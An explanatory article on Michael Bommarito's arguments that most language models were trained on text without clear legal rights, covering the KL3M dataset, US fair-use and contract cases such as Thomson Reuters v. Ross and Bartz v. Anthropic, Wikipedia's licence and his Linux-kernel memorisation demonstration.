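# Michael Bommarito on data provenance, copyright and AI training

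## Michael Bommarito and his public record on training data

Michael J. Bommarito II is a legal-technology entrepreneur and researcher who argues that the developers of nearly all large language models trained them on text they had no clear right to use. A large language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text, its training data, and uses them to produce new text. Bommarito's complaint concerns data provenance, the record of where a document came from and the legal terms for using it. He has made this argument in interviews, forum posts, a research paper and a draft book. He has also helped build KL3M (pronounced "Clem"), a dataset and a family of small models meant to show that developers can train models on legally safer text.

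Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz (2025) state the position most fully in *The KL3M Data Project*. They call the questionable collection of training data the most fundamental criticism of language models, ahead of bias, toxicity, lack of transparency and environmental impact. They see legal risk in both copyright and contract, and say that a developer who wins on copyright may still lose on contract.

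### Career and collaborators

Bommarito's closest collaborator is Daniel Martin Katz, a law professor at Illinois Tech's Chicago-Kent College of Law. The two founded LexPredict, a legal AI and consulting company, with their spouses, Jillian Bommarito and Jessica Katz. The global law company Elevate bought LexPredict in 2018 (Ambrogi, 2024, *All About KL3M, the First LLM Built from Scratch for Legal*). Legal IT Insider's *273 Ventures launches first large-scale legal dataset for building compliant AI models* lists the same four people as co-founders of 273 Ventures and gives 2022 as its founding year. Michael is the firm's chief executive and Jillian its chief risk officer.

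Legal readers knew him and Katz for testing successive GPT models on the US bar exam. With Ron Dolin, they edited *Legal Informatics*, a Cambridge University Press book on legal technology. Legal IT Insider described Bommarito in 2023 as a professor of law at Michigan State University. The 2025 data paper lists his affiliations as CodeX, Stanford's centre for legal informatics, and the Institute for the Advancement of Legal and Ethical AI (ALEA Institute), the nonprofit that now maintains KL3M.

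His exact position at the institute is unclear, because the paper lists all three authors there without titles. The evidence for the institute's founding date is also weak. *The Institute for the Advancement of Legal and Ethical AI (ALEA)*, a page in the AI model directory LLMReference, gives 2024 without citing a source. The year is plausible, because the description the institute published with one of the KL3M models was already announcing releases for the last quarter of 2024.

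### The record from 2023 to 2026

- August 2023: 273 Ventures released the Kelvin Legal DataPack, a commercial collection of more than 150 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of legal, regulatory and financial text, according to VentureBeat (2024).
- February 2024: The company released the first KL3M models, which it had trained on an English-language part of that collection.
- 2024: In *GPL2 kernel source as an MIT-licensed model* and other posts to the forum of the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the body behind the standard definition of open-source software, Bommarito objected to a draft definition of open-source AI because it passed over the legal status of training data.
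- April 2025: Michael Bommarito, Jillian Bommarito and Katz published the KL3M data paper and released a dataset of more than 132 million documents with it.
- 2025: Bommarito offered the public an archive of court files from at least 66 AI copyright cases, together with his commentary, which a friend's newsletter recommended in *BOMM AI / COPYRIGHT CASE DATABASE*.
- May 2026: He posted an unfinished draft of *The Commons Captured* (2026), a critical history of Wikipedia that ends with AI companies' use of it.

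The forum posts address draft 0.0.8 and date from the months before the Open Source Initiative (OSI) settled its definition. When the OSI published *Draft v.0.0.9 of the Open Source AI Definition is available for comments*, it was still working towards a stable release planned for the end of October 2024.

### Who said what

Much of this record is collective work, and the shared surname makes it easy to misattribute. The forum posts, the draft book and the commentary in the case archive are Michael Bommarito's alone. He writes in the first person on the forum, and in a neighbouring thread, *Explaining the concept of Data information*, he refers other participants to the Linux kernel post as his own. On the book's opening pages, he warns that he has not verified all the facts and quotations, and asks readers not to cite the draft. The book is therefore good evidence of what he thinks in 2026,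 but poor evidence about Wikipedia.

Michael Bommarito wrote the data paper with Jillian Bommarito and Katz, and its legal claims are not attributed to individual authors, so they are as much his co-authors' as his. The technical description of the 2024 model, ALEA Institute's *kl3m-003-1.7b Model* (2024), lists no individual author, and its assurances about the training data are the institute's.

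Most of the press coverage dates from the spring of 2024, when Michael was largely in the background. A certificate from Fairly Trained, a nonprofit that reviews whether developers had permission to use their training data, prompted the coverage. Fairly Trained named KL3M its first certified large language model in *Announcing our newly certified models (including LLM & speech) and new supporters*; Music Business Worldwide's *Non-profit Fairly Trained certifies an AI large language model* dates the announcement to 20 March. Jillian Bommarito had overseen the application, and she is the "Bommarito" who discusses it and KL3M in Ambrogi's podcast interview.

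Katz spoke to VentureBeat mostly about feasibility. He said the team had not been sure that anyone could train a model without enormous amounts of copyrighted material, and that he was surprised by how well KL3M performed on subjects outside law. Michael's remarks to the press, at the launch of the DataPack the previous summer, were about liability. The comedian Sarah Silverman had just sued OpenAI over the use of her 2010 book. "What if Sarah Silverman's case succeeds?" Michael asked Legal IT Insider, adding that law firms needed to know their training data would not "bite them".

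### A commercial interest

That remark was also a sales pitch, because 273 Ventures was offering the DataPack as data with clear provenance and commercial use rights, and law firms worried about Silverman's case had more reason to buy it. The chief technology officer of the British firm Travers Smith told Legal IT Insider that his firm was interested in being among the first to take it. 273 Ventures was also selling its KL3M models. Katz told VentureBeat in March 2024 that several law firms were already using them, though he would not name the firms, and the company did not publish a price.

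273 Ventures later donated the 2024 model to the ALEA Institute, which released it for general use on condition of attribution. The company kept the software it had used to collect the original data. The institute at first supplied a replacement dataset on request, with recipients paying the transfer costs, and by April 2025 the new dataset and its code were free to the public. Bommarito still gives a 273 Ventures address for comments on his 2026 draft, so he still has ties to the firm, but his direct stake in selling this data looks smaller than it was in 2023.

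Bommarito's interest as a seller of legally vetted data matters more for some of his claims than for others. Anyone can open a licence and check whether it requires attribution. But how likely a court is to hold a developer liable is a matter of judgement, and he has an obvious reason to rate the danger high. The assurances about his own product have also become more careful. In 2023 Bommarito described the rule behind the DataPack as "there can be no breach of contract or IP in using the data". The ALEA Institute wrote only that it believed the model's training data to be entirely in the public domain, and attached a licence in case someone later found otherwise. By 2025 Bommarito and colleagues were promising to minimise risk.

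### How a language model learns from text

A developer collects documents, usually by downloading them in bulk, then strips out the formatting and splits the text into tokens. The 2024 KL3M model has a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens. During training, the model takes a sequence of tokens and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

Take the words "Medical devices are regulated by", one of the sample prompts that the ALEA Institute supplies. Suppose that in the training document the next word is "the". If the model gave "the" a probability of 0.5, its error at that point is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. If it gave "the" only 0.01, the error is about 4.6. Training software averages this error over a long stretch of N tokens:

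L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the actual token at position t, and p is the probability the model gave it, given the tokens before it. The software then changes each of the model's parameters, its adjustable numbers, slightly in the direction that lowers L. This model has 1.7 billion parameters, and its developers repeated the step across a dataset of roughly 350 billion tokens.

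The finished model consists of those numbers, also called weights, rather than stored documents. It can still memorise some passages closely enough to reproduce them, especially text that recurs often in the training data. Copying can therefore happen when the developer downloads a document, when the developer stores cleaned and tokenised versions of it, and when the model produces a memorised passage. The legal answer for one of these copies may not hold for the others.

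More and better text generally makes a better model, so developers want books and journalism as well as text that is free. In its June 2025 order in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California observed that companies "have been unable to resist the temptation" to use protected works.

### Copyright and fair use

In the United States, copyright arises automatically once an author fixes an original work in a lasting form, such as paper or a computer file. It covers the author's expression, but not facts or ideas. Only the owner may copy, adapt, distribute, perform or display the work in public. A speaker on a call hosted by The Capitol Forum explained that anyone else who does one of these things infringes unless a defence such as fair use applies, the work has no copyright protection, or the person has a licence. Large AI developers have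 relied mainly on fair use. Bommarito and his co-authors built KL3M using works that had no copyright protection or that they had a licence to use.

Fair use permits some copying without permission. Section 107 of the US Copyright Act directs courts to consider four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
- the nature of the copyrighted work;
- the amount and importance of the portion used, relative to the whole work;
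- the effect of the use on the market for the work or its value.

Under the purpose factor, judges ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose and does not simply replace the original. Factual works generally get weaker protection than novels. The amount factor is awkward for AI developers because they tend to copy whole works, although courts have sometimes accepted complete copies where the new purpose required them. In *Discit ergo est*, Mahari and Longpre write that fair use is meant to allow secondary uses that benefit society, as long as they do not discourage people from creating.

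The market factor has proved hard to apply to language models because a model may never reproduce a given novel but still help fill the market with competing ones. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the judge refused to count lost fees for AI training licences as a harm. He thought a flood of competing works could be highly relevant, but that the authors suing Meta had not done enough to establish it.

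Judges weigh the fair use factors together, case by case, after the copying has taken place. A developer who relies on fair use therefore cannot be certain beforehand that the argument will succeed in court. Some other jurisdictions, including the European Union and Japan, have specific statutory exceptions for the automated analysis of text.

### Public domain, licences and terms of use

A work is in the public domain in a given country if its copyright has expired there or the law never protected it. US law gives no copyright to works that federal employees write as part of their jobs, which makes government documents an attractive source of training data. But a participant in the OSI thread *Explaining the concept of Data information* pointed out that the same documents can be under copyright abroad, and that the earliest Mickey Mouse, now in the public domain in the United States, remains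 protected in Germany because of an 1892 treaty. Katz made a similar point to VentureBeat about Britain, where public bodies can claim Crown Copyright over what they publish.

A licence is permission from the rights holder, usually with conditions. A permissive licence, such as the MIT licence for software, allows almost any use if the user keeps the copyright notice. The organisation Creative Commons writes standard licences for text, images and other works, some of which require credit to the author, forbid commercial use or forbid adaptations. Copyleft, or share-alike, licences let people change and redistribute a work if they release what they build from it on the same terms. The GNU General Public License, which covers the Linux kernel, and the Creative Commons licence that Wikipedia uses both work this way. A text can therefore be free to read and copy but still carry obligations for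 anyone who reuses it.

Terms of use are the contract conditions under which a website offers its content. Unlike copyright, which binds everyone, a contract binds only those who agreed to it, and websites and their visitors often dispute whether merely using a site counts as agreement. But a contract can also restrict uses that copyright allows. For example, a company that hosts public-domain court opinions may have terms that forbid visitors to download them in bulk or train a model on them.

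Whether the company could enforce such a term depends partly on preemption, the rule that federal copyright law can override overlapping state-law claims, including breach of contract. If the contract claim is preempted, only the copyright dispute remains. Otherwise, a website owner may be able to sue for breach of the terms even if the copying was fair use.

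## Copyright, contract and fair use: why he thinks most language models are legally exposed

Bommarito and colleagues make their case on copyright and contract in the opening sections of the 2025 data paper. On copyright, they argue that anyone who builds or uses these models carries a legal risk until the courts settle the question, but they do not say that the developers broke the law.

### Copying without consent

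Bommarito and his co-authors write that "practically all" existing language models use copyrighted material that developers took without consent or an explicit licence. They contrast this with older research practice. Linguists compiling text collections in the early years of the web hesitated to include web pages because of copyright, and bodies such as the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes language data to researchers, kept to the traditional rules. Other researchers treated the internet as raw material. Their work led to Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages used to train many early language models, and to later training datasets such as C4, the Pile and Dolma.

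Although search engines also copy web pages in bulk, Bommarito and his co-authors argue that indexing differs substantially from collecting whole works for training, but they do not explain how. The usual explanation is that an index sends readers to the original page, while a model's output may replace that page.

Bommarito and his co-authors are especially critical of Dolma. Its makers acknowledged that the law was changing but distributed copyrighted text anyway, arguing that the sources were public and other developers were already training on them. Bommarito and his co-authors call this "circular reasoning", and they are right that one developer's copying cannot make another's lawful. They make a similar complaint about Common Corpus, a dataset whose makers promised only uncopyrighted or permissively licensed text. They write that a cursory look turned up a significant quantity of restricted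 material, but they give no count or examples.

The developers in court argue that fair use entitled them to copy, and few dispute that they did. The authors object that courts decide this defence case by case, so a win for one developer may not carry over to the next. The rules also vary by country. According to a handbook the authors cite, more than forty countries, with over a third of the world's population, have provisions on fair use or "fair dealing", a related and usually narrower rule. A developer who sells a model worldwide therefore cannot rely on the American rule alone. But developers are not always exposed where there is no fair use rule, since the European Union and Japan have their own exceptions for text analysis.

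### Contract and the preemption dispute

Bommarito and his co-authors consider breach of contract a separate, less discussed risk. Much of the material in Common Crawl comes from sites whose terms of use prohibit automated collection, commercial use, redistribution or machine learning. Reddit, X and many news organisations have rewritten their terms to address AI training. Bommarito and his co-authors add that developers rarely give the attribution that even permissive licences usually require. They conclude that if a site's terms forbid machine learning, training on its content is "arguably" a violation, even if copyright law allows it.

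Whether that conclusion holds in the United States depends largely on preemption. Section 301 of the Copyright Act displaces state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright, and courts disagree about when contractual rights are equivalent. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a man bought a telephone directory on CD-ROM and put the listings online. Copyright did not protect the listings, but the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, still held him to the licence that came in the box. It reasoned that a contract, unlike copyright, binds only the people who make it.

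The opposing view is that terms of use binding every visitor to a website work much like a copyright, but without limits such as fair use. In 2022 the Second Circuit held that federal copyright law preempted a claim by the lyrics site Genius that Google had breached its terms by copying its transcriptions. In 2024 William Alsup, a federal trial judge in California, dismissed a contract claim by X against Bright Data, a company that collected and sold public posts. X's users own their posts, and he would not let X use its terms to create a private copyright system over them.

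Bommarito and colleagues describe preemption as the prevailing academic view but acknowledge that courts have not universally accepted it. They cite a survey of 279 cases by the law professor Guy Rub, who found that most courts follow the no-preemption approach. They call the survey recent, but Rub published it in 2017, before anyone was suing over language models. A national count is also a poor guide to how a particular court will rule. The Second Circuit's precedents bind the trial court in New York where the *New York Times* is suing OpenAI and Microsoft, and Alsup sat in the Californian district that heard the book authors' suits against Anthropic and Meta.

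The main training rulings of 2025 and 2026 did not settle the contract question, because they concerned copyright. Thomson Reuters, for example, also sued the start-up Ross Intelligence for tortious interference with contract (wrongfully causing someone else to break one), but the appeal covered only copyright. A newer suit includes the contract argument. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reports that Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic on 19 October 2026, alleging that it scraped their sites in breach of their terms of service and bypassed technical protections.

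Even a successful contract claim might be worth little. Contract law normally compensates for proven loss, while copyright law allows statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement.

The authors also seem to trust their contract argument less when they choose their own data. They generally skip contract review for public-domain documents, because no valid copyright exists "to support most contractual restrictions". Yet the court in *ProCD* enforced a licence over listings that had no copyright protection. If contract risk is independent of copyright, it should apply to public-domain text too.

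### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

In April 2025 the authors could cite one decision, against Ross, and two pending cases, *Kadrey v. Meta* and the *New York Times* case, which had survived early motions to dismiss. The pending cases were weak evidence, because surviving such a motion shows only that the complaint would amount to a valid claim if its allegations were true. The authors expected legal ambiguity to last "for years" and doubted that Congress would end it soon, since legislation would need support from both parties and probably new negotiations over copyright treaties.

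Ross built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. According to the appeal opinion by Montgomery-Reeves (2026) in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train the engine. Each memo paired a legal question with four to six passages, which the writers graded from "great" to "irrelevant". They based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters editors write for the company's Westlaw database.

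The case also shows how hard fair use is to predict. Judge Stephanos Bibas at first declined to decide the issue on summary judgment, meaning without a trial. In February 2025 he reversed himself, rejected the defence and found that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) noted that, in assessing market harm, he counted damage to a potential market for AI training data. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, called the technology "a decidedly niche application" and noted that Ross was by then bankrupt.

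The Third Circuit upheld the ruling on 29 September 2026. Montgomery-Reeves called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright, and that Ross had used them for a highly similar purpose while hoping to compete directly with Westlaw. According to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), the court found the use "minimally transformative at best" because training was only a step towards a rival product. On market harm, Mills quotes the court as saying the market for licensing headnotes as training text was "rapidly developing".

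Mills reads the decision too broadly in taking it to mean that training is never fair use where a licensing market exists or is emerging, because the court also relied on the direct competition and the similar purpose. The court stressed that Ross's system could not generate text of its own. Before the hearing, Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, had noted that the case also differed from the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI because headnotes are not very creative and Ross competed more directly with the owner of the material.

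Rightsholders still see a wider threat. Madigan (2026) presents that view in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Authors Alliance, which favours wide access to knowledge, criticises the court's handling of both fair use and merger. Merger is the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. The rule matters here because headnote editors generally follow the wording of the opinions they summarise.

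The Third Circuit had been more receptive to fair use five months earlier. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* describes the court's April 2026 decision in favour of UpCodes, a website that republished copyrighted building standards word for word after governments had written them into law. The court thought this was probably fair use, in part because the standards body had not proved harm to its market. Both results fit the warning in the KL3M paper that fair use depends on the facts of each case.

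### Bartz, Kadrey and the New York Times

The first two rulings on generative models came in June 2025, less than three months after the data paper. In both, the developers won on the question of training itself.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Anthropic had downloaded pirated books and also bought printed ones, mostly used, which it took apart and scanned. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* says Anthropic allegedly kept both kinds in a permanent "research library". Judge Alsup found that training was fair use, calling it "quintessentially transformative", according to Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic*. He also accepted the scanning of purchased books, but not the pirated library. The plaintiffs had not alleged that Anthropic's model, Claude, gave users infringing text, so he did not have to decide how that would have affected the case.

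Alsup then certified a class of owners of nearly seven million works, which exposed Anthropic to enormous damages. The company settled in August 2025 for about $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,100 a work. Mills says that the settlement received final approval in July 2026 and that Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files. Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC* notes that the deal covers only past liability for pirated works, so it does not license future training.

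Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* two days after the *Bartz* ruling, in the same district. He too found training to be fair use, even though Meta had used pirated books. But Debevoise's *Anthropic and Meta Decisions on Fair Use* (2025) says he strongly suggested that a better record might have changed the result. Chhabria took the danger of competition from machine-written books seriously, while Alsup compared it to the competition that results from teaching schoolchildren to write well. Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* accuses Alsup of glossing over the market factor. Skadden's *Fair Use and AI Training* (2025) warns against reading either decision as a sweeping endorsement of fair use, and counts about 40 training-data cases at the time.

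The *New York Times* alleges that OpenAI's models can reproduce its articles verbatim, so its case raises the question that *Bartz* left open. Mills listed the main generative AI cases as still in progress in late October 2026. Only one appeals court had ruled on fair use in AI training, in a case about a search engine.

The paper's prediction of prolonged uncertainty has therefore held so far. Its warning about cost has too, although Anthropic paid for pirating books, and the judge in that case had found the training itself lawful. The paper's list of cases was a less reliable guide to how courts would rule, since the judge in *Kadrey*, one of its examples, soon ruled for Meta.

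*Bartz* supports Bommarito's concern with provenance, because the legal outcome depended on where each copy came from. But Alsup's standard was much less strict than KL3M's. Under his ruling, a developer could train on a used book it had bought and scanned, even if the author never agreed to the training.

### Licensing and the frontier labs

Bommarito and his co-authors also make a moral argument, in stronger language than their legal one. They accuse AI companies of "seizing creative works" without payment, often from the people whose jobs the products may replace. They want AI development to be based on consent and existing legal rights.

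They also argue that labs undermine their own fair use claims by signing licensing deals, because a company that pays some publishers is "inherently acknowledging the property rights of creators". But a licensing deal is weak evidence of an admission, since a lab may pay to get better access or to avoid a lawsuit. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), the Supreme Court refused to hold a request for permission against a defendant who later claimed fair use.

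The deals matter more as evidence of a market. If publishers routinely sell training rights, a developer who takes the text for free may be depriving them of income. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count these lost fees because the reasoning is circular. An owner loses a fee only if the law entitles the owner to charge one, and that is the question before the court. The Third Circuit was willing to consider a developing market for training text, at least where the owner was already using the text to train its own AI products. Each new licensing deal therefore strengthens owners' arguments in courts that follow the Third Circuit, but does little for them in courts that follow the two California judges.

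Bommarito and colleagues doubt that fair payment to creators would slow innovation significantly, given how much money is going into AI. They are unconvinced by OpenAI's argument, made to the White House in 2025, that fair use for AI is a matter of national security. OpenAI said that if Chinese developers had unfettered access to data and American companies did not, "the race for AI is effectively over". The *Bartz* settlement gives Bommarito and colleagues some support, since Anthropic paid $1.5 billion and kept building models. But that sum covered only certain books, and a general duty to pay would cover far more of the text used to train models.

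Ross later tried the security argument in court but still lost. Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026) reports that Ross told the Third Circuit in March 2026 that fair use in AI training was "paramount" to national security. Ross also pointed to a Justice Department statement, which Thomson Reuters said did not help Ross's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*.

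Matthew Sag, whose work on fair use the KL3M paper cites, raises a harder, practical objection to licensing. He argues that it cannot supply enough data for large models. Publishers can sell a large archive in one transaction, but much of the web was written by millions of people whom a developer could not realistically find and pay. The paper's point about investment does not answer this objection, because money alone does not identify the owners.

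Compulsory licensing lets anyone use a work at a set rate without asking its owner, as US law already allows for new recordings of songs. The authors say it could balance payment to creators with continued innovation, and they consider a market-based royalty system more ethical than current practice. They do not propose rates or explain how to distribute the money. Compulsory licensing would also remove some of the consent that is central to their project, because owners could no longer refuse to let a model learn from their books.

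They also criticise AI ethics, which they say gives too much attention to openness and alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) at the expense of creators' rights. They may be right about the balance, but they don't measure it. Their evidence on ignored licences and changing website terms comes from audits by Shayne Longpre, Robert Mahari and colleagues, so at least some researchers in and around the field have studied the problem closely.

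### The case archive and his own use of the models

Bommarito's archive also makes it easier for others to check what the courts are doing. Anyone can download the filings from each case as a compressed file, and a wiki contains his observations. *RESOURCE * BOMM AI / COPYRIGHT CASE DATABASE* lists his commentary on *Bartz* but does not include his conclusions. The 2025 data paper, which predates the *Bartz* ruling, remains the fullest statement of his views on fair use.

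He has also studied and used the kind of model he criticises. The data paper opens by crediting language models with solving "many challenging real-world tasks", citing, among other studies, his and Katz's work on GPT-4 and the bar exam. Testing a model does not imply approval of how its developer trained it. The paper's acknowledgments are harder to reconcile with his argument, because he and his co-authors say there that they revised the text with help from language models, which they do not name. If practically all such models use text without consent, as they argue, they probably relied on at least one that does. This suggests that these models are difficult to avoid, even for people who object to them and have built their own, though it has no bearing on whether their legal arguments are correct.

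## Open licences: Wikipedia, the Linux kernel and the meaning of open-source AI

Some of the best text for training language models is openly licensed, and Bommarito objects that developers treat it as if it came without conditions. He argues that the duties to credit the source and to share adaptations on the same terms still apply after a model is trained on the text. His main examples are Wikipedia, which he and his co-authors kept out of KL3M, and an early version of the Linux kernel, which he trained a small model to reproduce.

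### Wikipedia in the data paper

Wikipedia began under the GNU Free Documentation License and moved in 2009 to Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike (CC BY-SA). An article may combine the writing of dozens of editors, who keep the copyright in what they wrote, so a developer who wants an exemption has no single owner to ask. Bommarito and colleagues point out that even the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the site, cannot change the terms on its own.

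Attribution is mainly a technical problem. A developer can easily announce that a model learned from Wikipedia, but crediting the particular articles behind an answer is much harder. Bommarito and his co-authors consider software that would match short runs of words in the output against the training data. They expect it to be expensive, to credit some wrong sources and to miss some right ones.

Share-alike is more of a commercial problem. If a model counts as an adaptation of the articles it learned from, its developer must release it under CC BY-SA too, and cannot sell it under a proprietary licence. Bommarito and his co-authors accept that the Foundation's reading of the licence is not definitive, but they left Wikipedia out because including it might restrict what KL3M's users could do. Other researchers made a different choice with the Common Pile, an eight-terabyte dataset of openly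 licensed text whose 30 sources include encyclopedias, according to The Signpost (2025), a newspaper written by Wikipedia editors.

The authors also claim that datasets such as the Pile, and the models trained on them, generally breach CC BY-SA, and that the breach would arguably remain even if training were fair use. But under version 4.0 of the licence, users need not comply with its conditions where an exception such as fair use applies. A developer who wins on fair use would therefore not have to credit Wikipedia's editors or meet the share-alike condition under that licence, although other websites' terms might still bind the developer.

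### What the Foundation told 273 Ventures

In early 2024, 273 Ventures asked the Foundation for permission to train on Wikipedia. Eloísa Granado of Wikimedia Enterprise, the Foundation's paid service for companies that reuse its content in bulk, replied on 22 March after consulting the legal department. Bommarito later published her email in *Clarification regarding Wiki content*, which he posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face under the username mjbommar.

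Granado wrote that a general notice to customers "would not be an adequate solution to compliance". It would have to reach everyone who received the content and be visible in a way that suited the medium. She explained that Wikipedia recruits volunteers from readers who follow links back to the site, and that language models don't provide those links. She added that many AI companies "may not be compliant" with the letter or spirit of the licences.

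The data paper makes Granado's answer sound firmer than it was. Its quotation omits the passage where she calls a general notice "a positive first step" and says it would "likely" fall short. She also wrote that she was describing general principles and Wikimedia's ideals, not giving legal advice. Her remark that later users would have to respect share-alike was about a training set containing Wikimedia text. She did not say whether a trained model inherits the licence.

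She was also more optimistic about compliance than the paper suggests. She wrote that a reuser could in theory credit an article simply to "Wikipedia", and that Enterprise customers training models had found the complexity high "but ultimately not-a-barrier". She had a service to sell, which may have influenced her view. The email is good evidence that Foundation staff doubted the industry's compliance, but weak evidence of what the licence requires of a model.

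The Foundation has publicly asked AI companies for money. eWeek's *Wikipedia Tells AI Firms to Stop Scraping and Pay* (2025) reports the Foundation's November 2025 statement that every AI model depends on the work of human editors. PYMNTS's *Wikipedia Urges AI Companies to Stop Website Scraping* notes that the Foundation did not threaten legal action.

The payments are for delivery, such as fast and reliable access to updated articles. Enterprise advertises "Zero Licensing Fees", and its customers must still follow the existing licences. When Reuters wrote of "licensing deals" in late 2025, The Signpost (2025) objected that the Foundation does not own the copyright and so cannot grant AI companies any extra permission.

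### *The Commons Captured*

In his 2026 draft, Bommarito uses the email to accuse AI companies of absorbing Wikipedia into proprietary systems without honouring its licence, and the Foundation of knowing this but continuing to sell to them. Enterprise brought in $8.3 million in the 2024–25 financial year, which he puts at about 4 per cent of the Foundation's revenue. He also blames shared politics and overlapping professional circles for the Foundation's reluctance to treat technology companies as opponents.

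He makes a good case that Wikipedia matters to these companies. English Wikipedia supplied only 3 per cent of GPT-3's training mix, but OpenAI trained the model on it 3.4 times over, compared with 0.44 times for Common Crawl.

His evidence of what the Foundation knew is weaker. Granado said that "many" AI companies "may not be compliant", but his preface says that "most" of the Foundation's enterprise customers were "not compliant". He quotes her correctly at the start of a later chapter. He also dates the reply to April 2024 and says Jillian Bommarito received it, so there may have been a second message. The March email does not contain the admission he stresses most, that 273 Ventures was the only company to have asked how to comply.

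Bommarito writes that Wikipedia's volunteers "have no standing to sue", while the Foundation had claims it chose not to bring. US copyright law supports the opposite conclusion, because only the owner of a right, or someone with an exclusive licence to it, can sue for infringement, and the editors own their text. He contrasts the Foundation with the *New York Times*, which did sue OpenAI, but a newspaper generally owns the articles its staff write. More realistically, the Foundation could have paid for an editor's lawsuit or published its reading of the licence.

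He also gives conflicting explanations of why share-alike failed. In one chapter he writes that the licence had no mechanism to constrain AI companies, and quotes an analysis calling share-alike "largely ineffective" for AI training. (He credits the quotation to Creative Commons there and to the Institute for Information Law later.) In another he insists that the licence was adequate and failed only because nobody enforced it. But if a model is not an adaptation of its training text, enforcing the licence could not have made its developer share the model. He cites *Kadrey v. Meta* as rejecting the idea that copyleft passes into model weights, but the plaintiffs in that case were suing over ordinary copyright in their books.

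The draft also goes further on fair use than the 2025 paper. Bommarito now argues that all four factors favour Wikipedia, partly because AI answers draw readers away. His main figure, an 8 per cent fall in human visits, is unreliable because, as he explains elsewhere, the lost traffic "had never been human".

Tarkowski and Valdelli (2026) give better figures in *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop*. The Swiss Wikimedia association commissioned this white paper, which does not represent the Foundation's views. They report that search engines' share of Wikipedia's human traffic fell from 48 to 36 per cent between 2022 and 2025. Google referrals fell by 22 per cent. That is a loss for a project that recruits its readers as editors and donors, but it is harder to present as a copyright loss, because the licence already lets anyone republish the whole encyclopedia, even commercially,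 and compete for the same readers.

### Linux as a Model

Bommarito had made a more technical version of the argument in 2024, when the OSI was writing its definition of open-source AI. Draft 0.0.8 required developers to release their code and model weights and to describe their training data, but not to publish the data or show that they had a right to use it. In *GPL2 kernel source as an MIT-licensed model*, Bommarito called training data the most important "dependency" of an AI system, meaning a component the finished product relies on. He argued that since open-source developers would not ignore the licence of a software component, they should not ignore the licences on data.

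To show what the draft allowed, he trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, to memorise version 1.0 of the Linux kernel, from 1994. The kernel is licensed under version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPL), but he released the model's roughly 5 million parameters under the permissive MIT licence.

The model card, *LaaM*, by mjbommar, contains the full recipe. Both training stages made 100 passes through the kernel source:

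| | Stage one | Stage two |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per adjustment | 64 | 1 |
| Learning rate (size of each adjustment) | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Purpose | Get safely near a solution | Memorise the text |

In the first stage, the software averaged the model's errors over 64 passages before each adjustment, so the model learned the general patterns of the code. In the second stage, the software made smaller adjustments after each passage, which let the model fit the exact wording.

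The model in his example, given no prompt, begins to print a kernel file, including the 1992–93 copyright notice of the programmer who wrote it. His sample code loads a larger version with 32 million parameters, so the printed text may not come from the 5-million-parameter model he describes. He gives no figure for how much of the kernel either model can reproduce.

Bommarito wrote that the model complied perfectly with the OSI's draft 0.0.8. He had documented the data, published the code and released the weights under an approved licence. He chose the MIT licence "for the sake of demonstration" and did not think the result was legitimate. If the weights contain GPL code, only its owners can offer that code on MIT terms. The exercise shows that a system could meet the draft even if its developer had no right to grant its licence.

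The demonstration proves that weights can hold a readable copy of a program. It shows much less about how commercial models behave, including how often ordinary training produces such a copy, because Bommarito designed this model to memorise. It trained on the same text 200 times, whereas GPT-3 trained on Wikipedia fewer than four times. Linux 1.0 had roughly 176,000 lines of code, so the model almost certainly had more parameters than tokens to learn. The 2024 KL3M model had about 200 training tokens for every parameter, and could not have stored all its training text this way.

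Bommarito called it an "exaggerated toy example" and cited research on memorisation in real models. In a follow-up in the thread, evidently also his, he complained that nobody would engage with the toy example and offered GPT-4o as a real case, linking to a file from the current kernel.

### Are the weights a copy?

The argument continued in the forum discussion of data information. One participant assumed that rights in the training data do not extend to the weights, because weights are the result of a computation. Someone replied that gzip, a standard compression program, also performs a computation, and asked whether the GPL stopped applying to a kernel file after compression. Bommarito probably wrote this reply, since it uses the same kernel file as the GPT-4o follow-up. In his own thread, he had asked whether he could drop 5 per cent of a program's files, compress the rest and put them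 under a new licence.

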